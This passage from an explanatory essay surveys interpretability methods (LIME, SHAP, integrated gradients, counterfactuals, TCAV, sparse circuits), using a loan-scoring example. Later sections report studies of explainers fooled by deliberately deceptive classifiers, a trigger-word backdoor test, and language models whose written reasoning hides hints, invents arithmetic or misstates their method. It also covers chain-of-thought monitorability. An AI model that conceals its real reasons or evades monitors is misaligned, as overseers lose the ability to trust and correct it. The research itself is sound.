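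Single weights also seem easier to interpret in these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested an automated method for describing what a weight does. Among non-zero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, the method found an interpretable description for up to 20–30% in sparse models and 0–3% in dense ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, reports that making models sparser for the sake of readability reduces their performance, although larger models improve the trade-off. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult, and training them takes much more computation than usual. In a post announcing the work, the lead researcher wrote that it was unlikely anyone would ever train a frontier model directly in this way. The OpenAI team also built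 linear maps between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that findings about the sparse model might help explain the dense one.

The circuits are also open to some doubt. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computations. The sparse weights are part of the model's design, but researchers obtain the circuits by pruning the model after training, which can introduce errors.

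#### Steerling-8B

The largest test of a concept bottleneck for language is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, used an automatic system to label the training text with 33,732 concepts. The model also learned about 101,000 further concepts without labels. Just before it chooses a word, it gives each candidate a score:

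score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The residual is the additional channel from the smaller experiment. The sum is exact, so a reader can see how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. On average, the two groups of concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure doesn't measure the share from the named concepts alone. The reader also can't see how the network decided which concepts were present, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

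To reduce leakage, they penalised overlap between the known and unknown concepts and, for much of the training, replaced some of the model's concept estimates with the labels. The penalty only partly worked. Their measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they later trained the model to follow instructions. Overlap makes the division of credit less certain, much as correlated features do on a scorecard.

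The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size. The base scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned scores are averages over a different set of six.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
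| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about six points below the average of the other models, but Madsen and colleagues describe it as competitive because those models used between two and 16 times as much computation in training. The instruction-tuned version scores roughly 20 points below the three best models in its column. These gaps can't be attributed to the concept bottleneck alone, since the models also differ in training data and methods. For instance, Steerling's training text contained little mathematics or code until a late stage.

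A fairer comparison needs models that differ only in the bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs at smaller sizes and found that the bottleneck had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with computation, with no sign that the performance loss grew. The smallest models complicate this finding, because the concept module made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues did not train an eight-billion-parameter model without the bottleneck, so its effect at that size is an extrapolation.

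#### Moving the decision out of the language model

Leonelli proposes leaving the language model opaque and having a Bayesian network make the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities. In his design, which is so far only a concept, the language model reads an application for a benefit and extracts facts such as income and residency, and the network then works out whether the applicant is eligible. Experts specify the network in advance, and an applicant could challenge a particular link in it. If the extracted facts contradict each other, the network prompts the language model to check the application again.

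The weak point is translating ordinary language into the network's variables, a problem Leonelli says is unsolved. If the language model misread an applicant's income as another plausible figure, the network might detect no inconsistency. It would then produce a fully readable chain of reasoning from a false premise.

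## Explanations added to a trained model

A lender that already runs an opaque model would have to replace it to use any of these designs, but it can analyse the existing model with post-hoc methods. The loan model is useful for testing these methods because anyone can compare their results with the formula.

The rejected applicant has a high income, high debt and a stable job, and her score is 40. A feature attribution needs a baseline to compare her with. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the all-zero profile, an applicant with none of the three features. That profile also scores 40, so the 20 points the rejected applicant gains from her income and job cancel the 20 she loses for her debt.

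The simplest method removes one feature at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Without the high income, her score would be 20, so income gets +20. Without the debt, it would be 60, so debt gets −20. Without the stable job, it would be 30, so the job gets +10. These numbers add up to +10, although the two applicants have the same score. The extra ten points are the bonus for having both a high income and a stable job. She would lose the bonus by losing either one, so the method counts it twice.

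### Local surrogates

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates a model in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. LIME makes altered copies of the input by leaving out some of its parts, obtains the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model g to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

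Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by limiting the number of features. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The parts of a text are words, and the parts of a picture are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out. LIME is model-agnostic, so it only needs to be able to query the model.

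For the rejected applicant there are just eight possible copies, counting the original, so an analyst can use all of them. If they all have the same weight, the best linear surrogate is

37.5 + 15I − 20D + 5J

The surrogate's score is wrong by 2.5 points for every profile, but its decision is right for all eight, so a test that compared only decisions would not detect the error. The surrogate also misrepresents how a stable job affects the score. It adds five points for a stable job to every applicant, but under the real formula a stable job adds nothing for applicants without a high income.

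The values also depend on the weights. If D² is the number of features that differ from the applicant's and σ is 1, income gets about 17.3 points and the job about 7.3. As σ shrinks, the values approach +20 and +10, which are the values we get by removing one feature at a time. No choice of σ fixes the problem for all applicants, because a linear surrogate has to give the job a single value, and the job's real value depends on income.

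Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear model may not be faithful where the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) adds that local surrogates can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. Anyone building a local surrogate has to trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the area it covers.

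### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to bring several attribution methods together under the name SHAP. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction looks forbidding, but there is an equivalent procedure. Start from the baseline, add the features one by one in every possible order, and average the change in output when feature i arrives.

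Three features can be added in six orders. Debt lowers the score by 20 points in every order. The job adds 10 points in the half of the orders where income is added first and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is +5. Income adds 20 points when it is added after the job and 10 when it is added before, so its average is +15. The three values add up to zero, the true difference between the applicants' scores, because the method splits the shared bonus equally between the job and income.

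Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline output and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's attribution doesn't fall.

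The proof doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't run with a blank input, so an analyst has to put something in its place. If the baseline is the average over all eight loan profiles, the applicant's values are +8.75 for income, −10 for debt and +3.75 for the job. If the baseline is an approved applicant who differs from her only in having no high debt, the values are −20 for debt and zero for the other features. Both sets are correct Shapley values, but they compare her with different baselines.

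An analyst can replace a missing feature with values drawn independently of the other features or with values that fit the features still present. When features are correlated, the first approach may create profiles of implausible people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent.

The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values. Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's and needs only model queries and some reference data. Deep SHAP is faster but works only on neural networks, because it passes contributions backwards through their layers. SHAP therefore includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

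### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Computing it efficiently for a neural network requires access to the network, not just its decisions. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence. If the loan features could take values between 0 and 1, the gradient at the applicant's profile would be +20 for income, −20 for debt and +10 for the job.

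Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

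IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. For the loan applicant, the job's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 10 as income increases along the line, so the job gets +5. Income gets +15 and debt gets −20.

These are also her Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

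Integrated gradients also depends on inputs that no applicant could have, such as half a stable job. If the lender replaced IJ in its formula with I²J, every applicant's score would stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, but the attributions would become +16.7 for income and +3.3 for the job.

### How far attributions disagree

The table collects the attributions for the same applicant and the same score.

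| Method | High income | High debt | Stable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | +20 | −20 | +10 |
| Gradient at her profile | +20 | −20 | +10 |
| Local surrogate, σ = 1 | +17.3 | −20 | +7.3 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | +15 | −20 | +5 |
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | +15 | −20 | +5 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | +15 | −20 | +5 |
| Shapley values, average baseline | +8.75 | −10 | +3.75 |
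| Shapley values, approved applicant as baseline | 0 | −20 | 0 |

In this case, every row ranks debt first or tied for first by size. Attribution methods agree less on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order of features. They trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, or the range of altered inputs that counts as local. In their view, every attribution method makes assumptions, and researchers should report them along with the numbers.

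### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual search avoids dividing up credit. It looks for the closest input x′ that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets this up as minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far the new input is from the original. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Unlike training, it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed. Gradients make the search efficient for large networks, but querying the model is enough for a small problem. For the rejected applicant, an analyst can try all three single changes and will find the one mentioned earlier, removing the high debt.

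When amounts are in euros, the answer depends on how the analyst measures distance. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. If debts typically differ from the median by €8,000 and incomes by €4,000, reducing debt by €8,000 counts as much as raising income by €4,000. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain.

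The closest input that changes a model's answer may still be useless or impossible. In image recognition, changes too small to see can alter a network's answer, and the altered images often lie slightly outside the range of real ones. For a loan, the closest change might concern something the applicant can't alter, so the paper recommends offering several counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals can provide evidence of discrimination. If a counterfactual changes the decision by changing an applicant's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In the paper's example, a small network predicts law students' grades, and some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not.

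### Concept vectors

Pixels and raw activations make poor explanations, so TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of testing whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then records the activations both sets produce in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary points towards "striped".

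For each picture x of a zebra, the analyst calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the network's score for "zebra". A positive S(x) means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 0.9 could reflect many tiny influences.

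A set of random pictures also produces a vector, though a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. TCAV needs the network's activations and gradients but no retraining. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it doesn't force the network to use the concept.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they approximately knew the right answer. They trained the networks on pictures with captions, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to see whether the networks relied on them. TCAV's results closely matched this check. They also showed 50 people saliency maps for some of the networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The participants were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants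 were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

A network that graded eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a sign of moderate disease had a relatively large influence on the "mild" grade, which gave a doctor a plausible source of the error.

### Features and circuits inside a network

The methods so far relate outputs to inputs or to a chosen concept. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the steps between input and output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with local explainability, which concerns a model's predictions for particular tasks. Researchers usually study a trained network through its particular activations and connections, so the analysis is post-hoc and model-specific.

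Suppose a small network computes the loan score, and one of its internal units outputs max(0, I + J − 1). An analyst who runs all eight profiles would see that the unit is active only for applicants with both a high income and a stable job. Setting the unit's output to zero lowers the rejected applicant's score from 40 to 30 and changes nothing for applicants without a high income. The analyst has found that income and job interact, which a single list of attributions doesn't show.

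Large networks are harder to read because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations h as a sum of a few recognisable features:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction representing one feature, zᵢ is the feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises large strengths or many nonzero ones, so most are zero for any given input. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it. They then trace how features affect each other and the output, and test the resulting circuit by strengthening or suppressing its parts.

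This gives more detail than a list of attributions, but it is still an approximation. The autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly, and a feature's name may be too broad or too narrow. Circuits can also be unfaithful, as one researcher argued about the pruned circuits in OpenAI's sparse models.

Attribution methods designed for inputs may not work well on internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features with the effects of changing those features in the model. In tests with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, SHAP gave some guide to which features mattered, with a correlation of 0.256 between its importance scores and the measured importance. It did not predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down, since that correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable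 from zero. The probe's own weights predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Removing features, LIME | Queries to the model |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries and reference data |
| Counterfactual search | Queries, though gradients make it faster |
| Integrated gradients, saliency maps | Gradients |
| Deep SHAP | The network's layers and reference data |
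| TCAV | Activations, gradients and examples of a concept |
| Features and circuits | Activations and weights, and the ability to change internal values |

A customer or outside auditor who can only submit applications can use only the methods in the first three rows. Queries also take time and money, and a lender may restrict them. The lender's own developers can use any of these methods if they have the model itself, but a lender that rents a model from another company may be as limited as an auditor.

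### Do the explanations change when the model does?

A faithful explanation should depend on the model. In 2018 it was a serious question whether saliency maps did, and researchers often judged them by appearance. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

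Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The maps still looked similar after randomisation because the shape of the object remained visible, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero.

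*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. The researchers used images with more than one object and trained networks to recognise only one of them, so a good map had to highlight that object and not the others. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so the 2018 result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is always insensitive to the model. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is correct, because a method that gave every attribution the wrong sign would still produce different maps when the weights changed.

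### Tests with known answers

A stricter test needs a model whose important features the researchers already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words on average. This shows that LIME found the right features in fairly simple models, but not that it weighted them correctly.

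In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one known kind of behaviour. In one, a feature's effect depends on another feature, as in the loan model. In another, one feature can cancel a second, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for these networks and for one that computes a logical "and".

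| Method | Interacting features | Cancelling features | Logical "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME, linear | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |

All five methods had an error of 0.000 on a simple weighted sum, and none was best in every case. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same kind of value, so much of the difference between them probably comes from their estimation methods.

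The known answers also depend on a choice by Lee and colleagues, who derived them by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. If the correct answer for the loan model were the effect of removing each feature, the Shapley values for income and the job would each be wrong by five points. Some of the errors in the table may therefore reflect a different way of sharing credit among features.

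Lee and colleagues also tested a language model that they had trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured how far each method concentrated its attribution on that word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing pieces of text one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, Kernel SHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. Removal suits this test because a single word controlled the response. Integrated gradients has to pass through points between two words, which don't correspond to any text.

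In a small comparison, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about integrated gradients. He found the method more stable and intuitive than SHAP on a model that classifies film reviews, partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". But he had no known correct explanations to check it against. People expect those words to matter, so an explanation that highlights them can seem intuitive even if the model doesn't rely on them.

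Software can add its own errors. On one of the hand-built networks, the default version of DeepLIFT in the popular Captum library had an error of 62.9, which fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected how the library applied the method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data that includes credit records, also found that no attribution method was best in all conditions, and warns against choosing one by reputation.

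### Models built to deceive

An organisation that wants to hide how its model makes decisions may design the model to mislead the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated purely by race or sex, one of them on German credit data, and showed that explanations from both methods could make them look harmless. The methods are vulnerable because they rely on artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on those than it does on real people's data.

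*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes from this line of research that any post-hoc method is limited in what it can guarantee in theory, although auditing explanations can still be useful in practice. An auditor of the lender would also want the record of real decisions, which would show any large difference in approval rates between similar men and women, whatever the explanations looked like.

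### Measures of faithfulness can disagree

For most real models nobody has a list of correct reasons, so researchers use indirect measures. One of them, infidelity, checks how well attributions φ predict the effect of changing the input by δ:

average of (φ · δ − [f(x) − f(x − δ)])²

On the loan model, the changes an analyst tries determine which set of attributions has the lower error. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, the attributions +20, −20 and +10 have no error, while the Shapley values have an average error of 16.7. If the analyst removes all three features together, the Shapley values correctly predict no change, while the first set has an error of 100.

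Other measures test a short list of reasons. Sufficiency measures whether the listed features alone would produce the output, and comprehensiveness measures whether the output would change without them. For an applicant with high debt and no high income, the debt is sufficient for rejection, but removing it would not lead to approval. The explanation "high debt" therefore does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

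Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two. They argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing these reasons with Shapley values. They found that the purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved, and that the procedure's mathematical properties can't settle those.

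Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in order of importance and track the output. The baseline, which replaces the removed features, affects these tests as well as the attributions themselves. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of methods on these tests is highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Madsen and colleagues propose that attributions should predict the effects of changes of a kind the model was trained on. Gradients fall short of this standard because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a word, and perturbation methods do so because the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data.

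### When an approximation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept much of this criticism. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, and they use approximations only for models too complex to understand directly. An approximation can be good enough for a limited purpose. For example, the linear surrogate for the loan model would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict its decisions. A counterfactual is designed for a limited purpose, since an applicant can use it without understanding the model.

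Finding faults is another such purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No separate group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The explanations only had to draw attention to the background, so their exact numbers hardly mattered.

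LIME also exposed a fault in a classifier that separated Christian from atheist messages with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and were unrelated to religion. A developer can check such a clue by removing the word and retraining. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the original classifier was 57.3% accurate on websites about Christianity and atheism, while a version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0%.

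The defence is weaker when the person who receives the explanation can't check it. A developer who doubts the loan surrogate can query the model again, but an applicant with a low income has only the explanation. If it lists a stable job as worth five points, she could spend a year finding one and gain nothing.

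## Whether a language model's written reasoning is designed in or added

A language model can write an explanation of its own decision. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads applications. For the rejected applicant, it might write: "The score starts at 40, income and job add 20 points, high debt takes off 20, and the total of 40 is below 50." The model may write this explanation before it decides and use it to decide, or write it afterwards because a loan officer asked for reasons. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a credit database, the explanation may be one entry in the log of those steps.

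A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, and it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Intermediate results that it writes down become part of its input, so later tokens can build on them. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. At first, people obtained them by asking a model to think step by step, but since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have also trained models to write them.

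*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the model uses the 13 it has written to calculate the sum, the text is part of how it reached the answer.

### One text, two possible roles

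The ISO/IEC taxonomy has two headings for written reasons, based on the role they play. Judging by their names, "rationale-based processing" means that a system works out reasons and then decides from them, while "rationale generation as auxiliary output" means that it produces reasons alongside a decision it could have reached without them. ISO/IEC puts neither among post-hoc methods or inherently interpretable components.

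The sentence about the rejected applicant fits either heading. One model might add up the points as it writes and reject her because the total is 40. Another might determine the rejection as soon as it reads "high debt", then write the same sum because loan decisions in its training data included such sums. The loan officer would see identical text from both models, but the second model's sum is only a justification because it had no effect on the decision.

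A language model that writes its reasoning before its answer can still use the original input when it produces the answer, and may ignore what it wrote. In a strict concept bottleneck, by contrast, the output has to depend on the concepts. Putting the reasoning first therefore doesn't settle whether it is designed in or added.

If the officer asks for reasons after the decision, the reply can't have influenced the decision, but it may still be correct. Barez and colleagues cite a case where such a reply was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of its features worked something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, and others calculated. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the carry-the-one method that schools teach.

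### Adding a hint to the question

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A lender could run the same test by adding "a senior colleague would reject this one" to some applications.

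In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues used the order of multiple-choice options as the hint, always putting the right answer in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option the model had picked. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

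Anthropic ran a more direct version of this test on newer models in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers put an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose it, although they would often have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and invented arithmetic that led to 4. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that the written steps had little effect on its answer.

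If a model uses a hint but doesn't mention it, its written reasoning is incomplete. The written steps may still have affected the answer, because the model could use both the hint and its own working. Researchers have to change those steps to test whether they did.

### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Barez and colleagues propose treating a statement in the reasoning as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. In the loan example, an analyst could change "high debt takes off 20" to "high debt takes off nothing" and let the model continue from there. If the model now approves the applicant, its decision depends on that line.

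If it still rejects her, the result is harder to interpret. The line may have had no effect on the decision, or the model may have corrected the line because it conflicted with the instructions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly withstood such changes but that their reasoning efficiency was significantly affected. This suggests that the models reacted to the edited text even when their answers stayed the same.

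Models also correct mistakes without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". Following the written steps would give a perimeter of 33 cm, so the right answer must have come partly from computation that the text doesn't show.

Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or leaving it out. Lanham and colleagues proposed a measure of this dependence in 2023. Within one family of models, they found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined the result in other models. As its title suggests, a low score may reflect a model's ability rather than a misleading explanation, because a capable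 model may answer an easy question correctly with or without the reasoning.

### Is unfaithful reasoning still useful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call reasoning faithful only if the stated reasons are sound, affect the answer and include every relevant cause. This requires more than an accurate account of what the model computes. If the lender's model rejected people because of their postcode and its written reasoning stated this, the reasoning would be accurate but not faithful by this definition, because a postcode is a bad reason to reject someone.

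They worry that people trust written reasoning because it reads well. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimated that 244 treated the chains as a way to make models interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems. They recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication, but not as an explanation unless someone has verified it by other means.

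METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* replies that this is too much to expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers to see the text as a scratchpad. A model has little reason to write down a step it can do without writing, but it has to write something when the task is too hard to do that way. Anthropic's earlier hint tests, which METR repeated, used hints as simple as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". All the models METR tested could understand them without any written reasoning.

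METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to math problems that the models otherwise always got wrong. Some clues were brainteasers or pieces of code that a model had to work through to find the answer. The problems were not multiple choice, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", reasoning that says the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7 to get 23, would count as faithful because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for the idea.

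In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. METR also gave another language model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. From these, o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the rest. It did about as well when the clue was so easy that the models often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

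These results don't contradict the low rates in Anthropic's study, because METR used harder clues and a looser standard. METR also needed a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and says this might have led them to mention clues more often than usual. The result gives the lender some reassurance about long calculations, but much less about a prejudice that a model can apply in one step, such as marking down applicants from one neighbourhood.

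In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that looked for security flaws in computer code. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, and removed the component along it. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 for random directions. The result is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws reflected something that affected its verdicts. Even when written reasoning is informative, the reader must be competent enough to use it.

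Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it agreed with human graders only 42% of the time. Grading everything "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. In a separate test, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning supplied the evidence.

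*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate matter, because reasoning could have both of these simpler properties and still be an after-the-fact reconstruction.

### What makes the answer depend on the text

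If written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it, it should become less informative as models learn to do more without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without written reasoning. Its measure is the time people need to answer questions that a model, working without written reasoning, gets right half the time. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

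In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how training affects monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They measured it indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how much it can control what its chain of thought contains.

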